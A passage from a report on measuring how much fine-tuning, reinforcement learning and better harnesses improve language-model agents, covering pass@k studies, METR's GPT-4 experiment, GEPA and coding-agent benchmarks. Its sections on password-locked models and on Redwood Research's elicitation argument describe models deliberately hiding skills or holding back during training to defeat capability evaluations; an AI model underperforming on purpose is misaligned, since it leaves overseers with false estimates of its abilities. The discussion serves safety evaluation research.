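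Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing in time. On the problems where training helped under the tighter limit, the trained models scored 68% and the original models scored 44%. Given 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80%. Where the original models already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from answering correctly more often.

Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of Yang's four sets of physics and mathematics problems. He also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just five still counted as newly solved after he sampled the original model again or read the solutions. In a separate experiment, Yang tried five ways of adding missing knowledge during training, by giving an 8-billion-weight model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. He could not show that any of them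 beat ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems. This was a small experiment by one researcher, but it suggests that giving a model information during training doesn't guarantee it will use that information later.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs they studied were too short. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers reported that ProRL, their method for much longer runs, let a model solve puzzles that the original did poorly on. Wu and colleagues, who include three NVIDIA researchers, tested the published ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the original 1.5-billion-weight model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the original could.

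The results vary by puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model solved 96% of questions at the first attempt, against 12% for the original model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the original 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the original 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. Longer training therefore enabled the model to solve more questions on some tasks, but overall, the questions it could no longer solve outnumbered those it could newly solve.

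The clearest case of an added ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, the experiment that started with partial credit and moved to pass-or-fail scoring. The model had to write programs in a puzzle language the researchers invented, so it can't have seen any solutions in pretraining. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. Afterwards it solved nearly all of them. However, the puzzles were all of one kind. In a separate set of simulation tasks, trained models did much better on harder or combined versions of familiar problems than on problems that needed a different approach.

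*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The researchers trained tiny language models from scratch on a text game in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so after the key fails twice, the better move is to switch to the hammer. Because the researchers wrote all the training games, they knew exactly how often each model had seen the switch.

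Whether a reinforcement run learned the switch depended mostly on how many groups of attempts were likely to include at least one successful switch. When about 10 such groups were expected over a whole run, one in ten runs learned it. With about 35, half did, and with about 80, nine in ten did. When the training games showed the switch in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement made it even rarer. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1 in 232 rate learned it. The figure of 35 changes with the training settings, so it can't be assumed to hold for a large model.

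On this account, much of what looks like a fixed limit depends on the amount of training. A standard training run in the toy game made 102,400 attempts. An evaluator who samples a model 64 times searches far less than someone who trains it, and may conclude that the model lacks an ability that would emerge and become common during a long training run.

The answer also depends on how narrowly one defines the ability. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. Training had made the model generally more likely to change tools after repeated failure, which let it solve a puzzle it had almost no chance of solving before.

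### Agents that use tools

An agent can be limited in the number of steps, or rounds, it may take per attempt as well as in the number of attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, it must first search for the director and then use the result in another search, so it can't do this with repeated attempts of one search each. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measured success with k attempts of at most T rounds each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search tool on 200 questions and tested it on 100 new ones that needed two linked searches.

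With one attempt, the agent trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the original, scoring 33.5% against 36.3%. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, it solved 81 questions and the original solved 77. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which the trained model did better with one attempt but worse with many. Zhai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning gives agents new abilities.

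Their evidence for this is thin. Five questions were solvable only after training and one only before. If training made no difference, six changed questions would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. On the mathematics problems they used as a control, which the training didn't cover, three were solvable only after training and three only before. The trained agent also needed no more searches than the original. It seems mainly to have got better at drawing the right answer from what it found.

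Supervised fine-tuning on expert transcripts for the same 200 questions reduced the number solved to 73. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the supervised agent missed, and missed only one that the supervised agent solved, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. The supervised agent had become repetitive, using about 15 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at each question, compared with about 40 for the original agent.

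Imitation does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k well above the original model's at every k they tested. Wu and colleagues trained one mathematics model on the same large dataset with supervised training and with reinforcement learning. Supervised training kept or widened the range of problems the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. A couple of hundred similar transcripts may teach a single routine, while a large and varied collection can teach solutions the model would rarely find on its own.

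*KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning let a search agent solve tasks beyond the abilities of the original model, GLM 4.5 Air. The researchers sorted questions by whether the original model answered them correctly in all, some or none of 16 attempts, and training moved questions into groups with more correct answers. However, the questions came from the training data, and a model that solves a task one time in twenty will often fail all 16 attempts, so the original model may already have been able to answer some of these questions occasionally.

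On programming tasks, much of the gain may lie in finishing work the original agent had nearly completed. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs by a coding agent before reinforcement learning. The median run passed 86% of the tests for the change it was supposed to make, and 84% of the runs broke nothing that had worked before. An agent that gets this close must have many of the necessary skills. But the remaining tests may depend on an idea the agent never has, and we can't rule that out from the share of tests it passed.

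*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that fine-tuning both revealed and added abilities in agents that work at a computer's command line. After training on short transcripts from a teacher model, an agent solved 24 tasks, 15 of them in only one or two of eight attempts. Training on transcripts three times as long mostly made the agent more reliable on such tasks, and on one it went from two successes to seven. A few tasks became solvable only after training on long transcripts. Successful runs on these took 20 to 33 rounds of trial and adjustment, which short transcripts rarely contained.

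In the agent results, much of the measured gain comes from greater reliability on tasks the model could already sometimes complete. This can matter a great deal, because an agent that succeeds in one run out of eight is of little use. The evidence that fine-tuning adds wholly new abilities is weaker, and it is strongest where the training supplied something extra, such as partial credit or a teacher's transcripts.

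### Skills locked behind a password

Another way to study elicitation is to start with a model that is known to have a skill but doesn't show it. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by fine-tuning a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming test, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights copied the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to restore the skill without the password.

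Restoring the hidden performance took very little training. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of it. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Training on one subject usually restored performance on the others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password.

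How much of the hidden skill returned depended on the quality of the demonstrations. Locked models trained on examples from a weak Llama model outperformed it but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. The researchers said this weakens evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Training on good reference answers also left a large gap on a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, where the hidden skill came from reinforcement learning and was better than the references.

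Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked model's skill at programming and at explaining mistakes in code. It did worse on competition mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model too weak to find many correct solutions. It failed when the locked model produced only random tokens, because there were no successes to reinforce.

A password lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models on a toy task and found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many. They had also trained the hidden skill into most of their models shortly before locking it, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill only partly learned in pretraining. The experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can reveal a well-developed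 skill with few examples, but they weren't designed to test whether it can add one.

### When elicitation sets an upper limit

A developer that has done its best to elicit an ability would like to treat the result as an upper limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes an upper limit on what people could get out of the model by modifying it from one on what the model itself might do once it is in use. Redwood is the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt and Roger worked on the password experiments.

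To estimate the most that people could do with a model, the developer hires a red team to act as attackers and has to show that the team is at least as capable as real attackers. A hundred full-time contractors may well be more capable than the likely lone terrorists, but they can't match everything the research community will invent over the following years. Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve, which helps as long as the developer keeps the model on its own secure servers. After an open-weight release, the developer can repeat the test but can't take the weights back. Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or adds one makes no difference here, because an attacker can use it either way.

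Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or adds one matters when the developer wants to know what the unmodified model might do. If training teaches the model a skill it lacked, the test result overstates the danger. Developers can reduce this problem by training and testing on different tasks, but then the training may not bring out the ability the test is meant to measure.

Redwood describes two arguments that an evaluation has brought out a model's full ability. One relies on prompting a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained not to refuse requests, and the other on fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task. Each argument has three premises, and all six are open to objection.

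| Method | Premise | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a helpful-only model | The developer has listed the ways in which the model might underperform | The list covers only what the developer thought of |
| | Helpful-only training removes most of them | It may miss underperformance that appears on just a few kinds of task |
| | Those that remain are unlikely | Odd scores could reveal them, but for some skills nobody knows what score to expect |
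| Fine-tuning for the task | Underperformance on the test tasks also appears on the training tasks | With ten tasks split evenly, a problem may affect only one of the five test tasks |
| | Underperformance lowers the model's training score | People may be unable to demonstrate or recognise the model's best work |
| | Where it does lower the score, training removes it | Demonstrations may be too few, or reinforcement may never sample the better strategy |

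A model might also hold back deliberately during training, which would undermine several of these premises at once.

There is already some evidence that training on human demonstrations can cause problems. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training an agent to copy the experts could remove a habit that works well for it. The password experiments showed a related loss when the demonstrations were worse than the skill hidden behind the password.

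Redwood Research thinks experiments give better assurance than arguments, and recommends testing each elicitation method on several kinds of models built to underperform. But researchers can only build such a test around performance they already know how to produce. If a model has an ability nobody has brought out, they have no score to compare the elicited result with.

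## How to measure the gain over prompting and harnesses

A team that fine-tunes an agent usually reports its score before and after training. Some of that gain might also have come from a better prompt or an extra tool. To find out what the training contributed, the team has to give the original model the best harness it can build and then see how much fine-tuning adds. That remainder is the headroom:

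H = S(θ′, h′, c) − S(θ, h, c)

Here θ and θ′ are the original and tuned weights, and h and h′ are the best harnesses for the original and tuned models. The inference cost of running the agent on one task is c, and S is the success rate on held-out tasks. The cost and the tasks must be the same for both models. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes similar conditions for comparing changes to a model with changes to its harness: fixed criteria for accepting the work, held-out tasks and a shared resource budget.

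### The refund agent with a weak and a strong baseline

Suppose the shop measures its refund agent on 100 held-out requests and gets these success rates. The numbers are invented.

| | First harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 78% |
| Tuned model | 80% | 84% |

If the shop never improves its first harness, it will report a gain of 20 points from fine-tuning. If it improves the harness after training and compares the result with the untrained model in the first harness, it will report 24. With the better harness, the model scores 78 before fine-tuning and 84 after, so the headroom is 6 points. The better harness already uses code to enforce most of what the training taught the model, such as reading the returns policy before paying.

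A team can also make the opposite error and understate the headroom. If it tests the tuned model in the first harness and the original in the best one, it measures a gain of 80 − 78, or 2 points.

Nobody knows the best harness, only the best one found. The measured headroom therefore equals the true headroom, plus the points the best harness would have added to the original model's score, minus the points it would have added to the tuned model's score. If a team spends six weeks on training and an afternoon on the baseline prompt, it will probably miss more points for the original model and so overestimate the gain from fine-tuning.

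A harness search can miss large gains. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a program that reads an agent's transcripts and rewrites its harness. On development tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark for assistant agents, it reached 72.3% with about 1,000 rollouts. Two earlier optimisers, GEPA and Meta-Harness, levelled off at 64.6% and 61.5% after about 2,800. A team that had stopped at GEPA could have credited fine-tuning with nearly eight points that a better harness could also have provided. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reports a method that beat GEPA on every prompt-writing task tested, with the same number of model calls.

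Scores on development tasks overstate how good a harness is, just as validation scores overstate how good a saved model is. When AutoSaddler optimised a harness on a different set of GAIA2 tasks, the gain over the starting harness was 5.9 points. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) addresses this problem by withholding its test tasks until the optimiser has chosen its final harness. Across 111 scored runs, the gains varied substantially with the task and the starting harness.

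*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) keeps the model fixed and compares the pass@k of a starting harness with that of an optimised one on the same test tasks. This lets researchers ask whether a harness adds abilities or only reveals ones the model already has, as they do with reinforcement learning.

### Cost, refusals and the choice of tasks

Comparing agents at equal inference cost matters because an agent can often score higher by working longer. Suppose the tuned refund agent spends 8 cents per request and the original spends 4. With 8 cents, the original could handle each request twice and use a checking step to pick the better attempt, which might raise its score from 78% to 81%. The headroom at 8 cents would then be 3 points.

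Fine-tuning can also make an agent cheaper without making it more successful. If the tuned agent reached 78% for 2 cents, the shop would halve its bill, but the headroom at 4 cents might be close to zero. A single number doesn't show this, so it helps to measure both models at several budgets. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) does so on four tasks, including function calling and database queries. Each agent is tested with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a maximum number of turns and is told how many it has left. Turns are only a rough measure of cost, since one turn can be much longer than another.

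A better prompt can make a model both more accurate and faster. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used GEPA to rewrite a DeepSeek model's prompt for a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, and average response time fell by 30%. The new prompt told the model to output only its final answer and explained the expected format, such as exact values instead of decimals. Part of the gain therefore came from formatting, because the grader had been rejecting answers that were close but not in the expected form. Fine-tuning against the same grader would probably teach the model the same conventions, and a team that used a plain prompt as its baseline would mistake the resulting gain for better mathematics.

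Refusals should be counted separately from other failures. Suppose the original refund agent, in its best harness, refuses 4 of the 100 requests and succeeds on 78 of the other 96. The tuned agent refuses none and succeeds on 84, including 3 of the 4 that the original refused. Half of the six-point headroom then comes from fewer refusals and half from better work on the rest. This split may not matter to the shop, but it should matter to a safety tester. If the tester already uses a helpful-only model, adding all six points to that model's score would count the gain from fewer refusals twice.

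Headroom also depends on which tasks are in the test. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, the web-browsing agent gained 22 points on ten tasks it usually failed. On eleven tasks it had mostly mastered, the best run gained 3.6 points (95% interval 0 to 10.9). Neither figure measures the gain for web browsing in general.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an attempt to measure how much extra work after pretraining improves an agent, partly to inform the safety margin it had proposed for evaluations. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including repairing servers, building a small website, breaking into practice machines and answering difficult science questions with a web browser. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents.

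METR ran GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in four harnesses of increasing complexity:

- A basic harness had a short prompt and let the model run commands and Python code.
- A chat harness used OpenAI's own message format and its syntax for calling tools.
- An "all tools" harness added file editing, web browsing, vision and tools for structured reasoning.
- The most elaborate version had the model propose eight actions at every step and carried out the one that a reward model rated highest.

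METR made the reward model by fine-tuning a copy of the same model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. OpenAI's service offered METR only supervised fine-tuning at the time. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by that point.

In the basic harness, the raw pretrained GPT-4 scored 5±2% and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30±6% (ranges are 95% intervals). OpenAI's post-training therefore added about 25 points, roughly as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the most elaborate harness. METR's additional work on the released GPT-4 raised its score to 38±6%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

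Neither figure is headroom as the formula defines it. METR fine-tuned only the copy of the model that it used as a judge, not the one that chose the actions. The judge also had to read everything, so the most elaborate agent used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps. The 8 points combine the effects of a better harness, more computing and one fine-tuned component.

However, METR's basic harness was a fairly strong baseline. Two popular open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse with the same model. A team that used one of them as its baseline could have reported a large gain from fine-tuning that only brought the agent up to the level of METR's basic harness.

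The 8-point gain is not statistically significant because 195 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. If an agent's true success rate is 30%, its score on 195 tasks has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 195), or about 3.3 points. At 38%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of √(3.3² + 3.5²), or 4.8 points, and a 95% interval of about ±9.4 points. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 17. METR would have needed about 550 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point gain.

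Running both agents on the same tasks can narrow the interval, because then only the tasks with different outcomes matter. An eight-point lead on 195 tasks is a net gain of about 16 tasks. The improvement would be clear if the higher-scoring agent solved 20 tasks that the other failed and failed 4 that the other solved, but it could easily be luck if those counts were 46 and 30. Agents vary enough between runs for many tasks to flip in both directions. Agents also tend to pass or fail tasks in the same family together, so 195 tasks carry less information than 195 unrelated ones would.

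METR gave several reasons why its estimates might be too high. It had picked tasks whose difficulty it expected to suit these agents, and it included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded at least once. This selection exaggerates differences between agents of about that ability. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw pretrained model, so the model's 5% score was probably lower than it could have been, which would inflate the measured gain from OpenAI's post-training.

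Other limitations may have led METR to underestimate the gain. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have done less training and left more room for improvement. METR tried a somewhat idiosyncratic set of techniques and did not train the acting model on human demonstrations. It also put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents. If GPT-3.5 Turbo could have done better with the same attention, the gap between the two models was smaller than it looked, and METR's improvement was a larger fraction of a model generation.

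METR thought significantly larger gains were likely, especially for someone with access to the weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service. Outsiders have since gained such a service in reinforcement fine-tuning, but developers now also include reinforcement training on agent tasks in their own post-training. The 8 points are a historical measurement, and we can't use them to estimate how much fine-tuning would add to a model released in 2026.

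### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

METR built its harnesses by hand. Automatic prompt search allows a more controlled comparison, because researchers can run it and reinforcement learning on the same model and training tasks. Later work most often starts from the comparison in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

GEPA runs the system on three training tasks at a time. A language model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool. It keeps any prompt that is best on at least one validation task, even if the prompt's average score is unimpressive, so that useful ideas aren't lost.

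Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task set.

| Task set | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
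| PUPA (protecting private data in queries) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, with about a sixth of the rollouts on average. The "35 times fewer" in the paper's abstract is the most favourable case, and it counts only the rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt. GRPO scored higher on AIME, but AIME has only 30 problems, each tried five times, so GRPO's lead amounts to about two problems. GEPA's 19-point lead on HotpotQA, which has 300 test questions, is far too large to be sampling error.

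GEPA had better information than GRPO, though. On the search tasks, it received written feedback naming the documents the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. It therefore isn't clear how much of GEPA's lead came from optimizing prompts rather than from the better feedback.

The training was also fairly modest. After trying several settings by hand, the researchers used GRPO to train a rank-16 LoRA adapter for 500 steps of 48 rollouts each. They note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their settings accumulate gradients over 20 steps before each update, so if those are the same steps, the weights changed only 25 times. The one-point gain on HotpotQA looks more like the result of too little training than the limit of what training can do. However, the gap was similar when they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer.

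Whether prompting or fine-tuning came out ahead also depended on the prompt optimiser. MIPROv2, the leading optimiser before GEPA, averaged 47.8 on the same six sets, slightly below GRPO. If Agrawal and colleagues had compared GRPO only with MIPROv2, they would have found a small advantage for changing the weights.

The headroom can't be calculated from the table. The formula's first term is the score of the trained model with prompts optimised for it, but the trained model kept its starting prompts. GEPA's score gives the second term, the original model with good prompts. The systems tested were also mostly short pipelines with fixed steps, not agents that choose their own tools for dozens of turns.

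A team can move a prompt to another model, a practical advantage over an adapter trained for one model, which can't be moved this way. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

Later results are more mixed. In *p1* (2026), GEPA's prompts left small models close to their original scores on reasoning benchmarks with varied problems. The paper attributes this to prompt search getting little useful signal when no single instruction helps with most of the problems. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive with GEPA but GRPO did better on some tasks. It suggests separating what a method could achieve in principle from how efficiently it searches and what feedback it receives. The distinction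 matters because a prompt search may win with few rollouts only because it had richer feedback, or lose because it missed an instruction that would have worked.

### Changing the prompt and the weights together

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), including GEPA's lead author, Agrawal, gave reinforcement learning a much better chance. They trained Qwen3 8B to predict the output of programs and on HoVer-hard, a difficult version of the evidence-finding task, and trained a related model on mathematics. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps or until the score levelled off. They wrote that prompt optimisation alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights, a considerable shift from the 2025 paper's emphasis.

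Their own method alternates prompt optimization with reinforcement learning. Every six training steps, GEPA writes four or eight prompts for the current model, and each task's rollouts are spread over those prompts. The combined method reached the best score of plain reinforcement learning in a third of the steps on two task sets and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics. The researchers fitted curves to the scores to estimate where they would level off. On HoVer-hard, the estimates were 25.0% for the combined method and 17.3% for reinforcement learning alone. The estimated gaps on the other two task sets were 4.4 and 2.9 points.

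On HoVer-hard, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the original weights with the evolved prompt scored 10.6%, and the trained weights with the evolved prompt scored 21.2%. With the evolved prompt, training therefore added 10.6 points. This is close to a measure of headroom, but GEPA wrote that prompt for the trained model. The original weights might have scored more than 10.6% with a prompt written for them, which would make the headroom smaller. The trained weights also did much worse without the evolved prompt, so testing a tuned model outside the harness it trained in can badly understate what it can do.

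Training the weights raised the mathematics score from 20.0% to 47.2%, which was nearly all of the gain. The mathematics tests used a base model with some supervised training because Qwen3 8B was already too good at the benchmarks. Tiwari and colleagues think this model was weak at following instructions, which would limit how much any prompt could help.

Prompt search can also help reinforcement learning get started. On a path-finding puzzle like Prakash and Buvanesh's, reinforcement learning alone earned hardly any reward for about 250 steps. With GEPA's prompt search, rewards appeared after about 50 steps. GEPA used written feedback on where each attempted path had gone wrong to write new prompts, and those prompts produced the first successes. So although a strong harness may explain a gain attributed to training, it can also make a larger gain from training possible.

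*Beyond Weight Updates* (Chen, 2026) studies agents that run for many turns and reports results for all four combinations of original or trained weights with the original or evolved harness. Chen, an independent researcher, used a coding agent called Codev on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), 150 from OfficeBench (office work across several applications) and 100 from Terminal-Bench (command-line work). Training the weights took about 800 hours of GPU time, while GEPA evolved the harness in about four hours with no GPU training. The last two rows of the table follow from the first four.

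| Success rate, % | SWE-bench Verified | OfficeBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, original harness | 31 | 28 | 35 |
| Trained weights, original harness | 52 | 49 | 55 |
| Original weights, evolved harness | 48 | 51 | 46 |
| Trained weights, evolved harness | 61 | 63 | 64 |
| Gain from training in the original harness | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Gain from training in the evolved harness | 13 | 12 | 18 |

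With the original harness as the baseline, training appears to add about 20 points on every benchmark. With the evolved harness as the baseline, it adds 12 or 13 points on two of the benchmarks and 18 on Terminal-Bench. Chen suggests that getting command syntax exactly right depends on fluency, which training improves more easily than instructions do. On OfficeBench, evolving the harness did slightly better than training.

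These are the closest available figures to headroom for agents, but they are rough. Each comes from a single training run, and sampling error alone is about ±10 points for the 13-point figure, ±11 for the 12 and ±14 for the 18. The trained model used the same evolved harness as the original model, so a harness evolved for the trained model might have added a few more points.

The two setups may also have used different numbers of tokens. Chen lists a median of 0.8 million tokens per task for the evolved harness alone and 2.3 million for the combination. But the agent could take at most 50 turns with 32,000 tokens of context each, or 1.6 million tokens in all, so one ordinary attempt can't have used 2.3 million. If the combined agent really did use nearly three times as many tokens, part of its lead came from the extra computing, and the original model should have had the same token budget.

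## Gains reported for fine-tuned agents

Most public results for fine-tuned agents come from programming, where a software project's own tests can be used to grade the agent's work. In nearly all of them, the people who trained the agent also measured it, usually by running the original and tuned models in the same harness. Few gave the original model a harness tailored to it, so the reported gains probably overstate how much room fine-tuning has to improve performance.

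### DeepSWE and other early coding agents

Later papers on training coding agents often cite DeepSWE, an open-weight agent from July 2025. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how the company and the research team Agentica trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-weight model, by reinforcement learning alone. Each of about 4,500 training tasks gave the agent a public software project and something to fix or add. The agent had a command line, a search tool and a file editor. It received a reward of 1 if its change passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.

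The team tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one attempt | 23% |
| DeepSWE, one attempt | 42.2% |
| DeepSWE, one attempt chosen from 8 | 57.9% |
| DeepSWE, one attempt chosen from 16 | 59.0% |
| DeepSWE, at least one success in 16 attempts | 71.0% |

The announcement led with the 59% score. Training accounted for about 19 points of the rise from 23% to 59%, and repeated attempts accounted for the other 17. The team chose among the attempts by combining a model trained to recognise correct changes with tests written by another model. Without the training, Qwen3-32B might have gained as much from 16 attempts, but Together AI doesn't report a score for it under those conditions.

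The team removed every training task that came from a project in the benchmark, which kept the training and test tasks well separated. It plotted the benchmark score during training, so if it used that curve to choose the final version of the model, 42.2% is slightly too high. A gain of 19 points on 500 tasks is far too large to be chance, though some of it might have come from a better harness.

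The final run took six days on 64 H100 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would cost around $23,000, not counting failed experiments or the CPUs that ran 512 copies of the software projects at once.

Several of those experiments failed. The team used reinforcement learning on four models that had first learned to imitate transcripts from Claude, and none had improved after 100 rounds. Imitation before reinforcement learning therefore does not reliably help, though it has helped elsewhere. Training on two other collections of tasks also brought little improvement, often because every attempt in a group failed.

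A second project started lower and gained more. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-weight model rose from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified. The training began with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates only successful attempts, and continued with a reinforcement learning method called DAPO. Qwen3-32B, less than half the size, began at 23%, so part of the 28-point gain may have come from correcting an unusually weak start.

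Fine-tuning by outside developers did not give either agent a lasting lead. In Together AI's own comparison, Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained for coding, scored 46.6% with one attempt, though in a different harness. By autumn 2025, a new version of the much larger open-weight model Kimi K2 scored about 69%.

### What replaced SWE-bench Verified

These early scores should be read with some caution because SWE-bench Verified is flawed. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in early 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory. Its audit also found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems examined. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

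DeepSWE's filter kept the benchmark's projects out of the fine-tuning tasks, but Qwen3-32B may have seen the real fixes in pretraining. A remembered fix raises the score both before and after training, so it should affect the gain less than it affects the final score. Still, reinforcement learning makes rare successes more common, and some of those could have been remembered fixes. SWE-rebench collects newer tasks to avoid this problem, and the 72-billion-weight agent's results there are a partial check. It scored 35% and 31% on two monthly sets, not far below its 39% on the original benchmark.

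Researchers now use several tests, including SWE-bench Pro, which is harder, and Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of command-line work. Companies have also written their own, such as the one Cognition presents in *Introducing FrontierCode*. On its main set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 first scored 34.3% and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 16%.

The new tests change quickly, which makes it hard to compare scores over time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 appeared in August 2026, a month after version 3.0. It dropped eight tasks and repaired 19, according to a blog post cited in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. Cognition's SWE-2 model scored 50.0% on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1 and 24.1% on FrontierCode 2.0.

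The harness also affects scores on the newer tests. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 in a plain command-line harness and in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The smallest, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 37.4% in the plain harness and 52.1% in Codex. The middle model scored 12.4 points higher in Codex, and the largest 4.2 points higher. OpenAI may have trained these models to work in Codex, so that training could explain part of the difference. Even so, nano gained 14.7 points with no change to its weights, nearly as much as DeepSWE gained from training.

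### Cursor's Composer models

Companies that sell coding agents have since trained much larger models. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and Cognition, which makes Devin, both start from open-weight Kimi models made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both report scores for the original model, the tuned model and closed models released around the same time.

| Tuned model and its original | Test | Original | Tuned | Best closed model listed |
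|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 (March 2026), from Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | GPT-5.4, 63.9 |
| | SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | GPT-5.4, 76.8 |
| | Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | GPT-5.4, 66.5 |
| SWE-1.7 (July 2026), from Kimi K2.7 Code | FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1 | 42.3 | Opus 4.8, 46.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | Opus 4.8, 86.9 |
| | SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.5 | 77.8 | Opus 4.8, 84.4 |
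| SWE-2 (September 2026), from Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 | GPT-6 Astra, 53.3 |
| | DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 | GPT-6 Astra, 74.1 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | Fable 5.1, 91.4 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | GPT-6 Astra, 57.9 |

(DeepSWE 1.1 is a benchmark that happens to share the 2025 agent's name. For Composer 2, the table uses scores from Cursor's own harness.)

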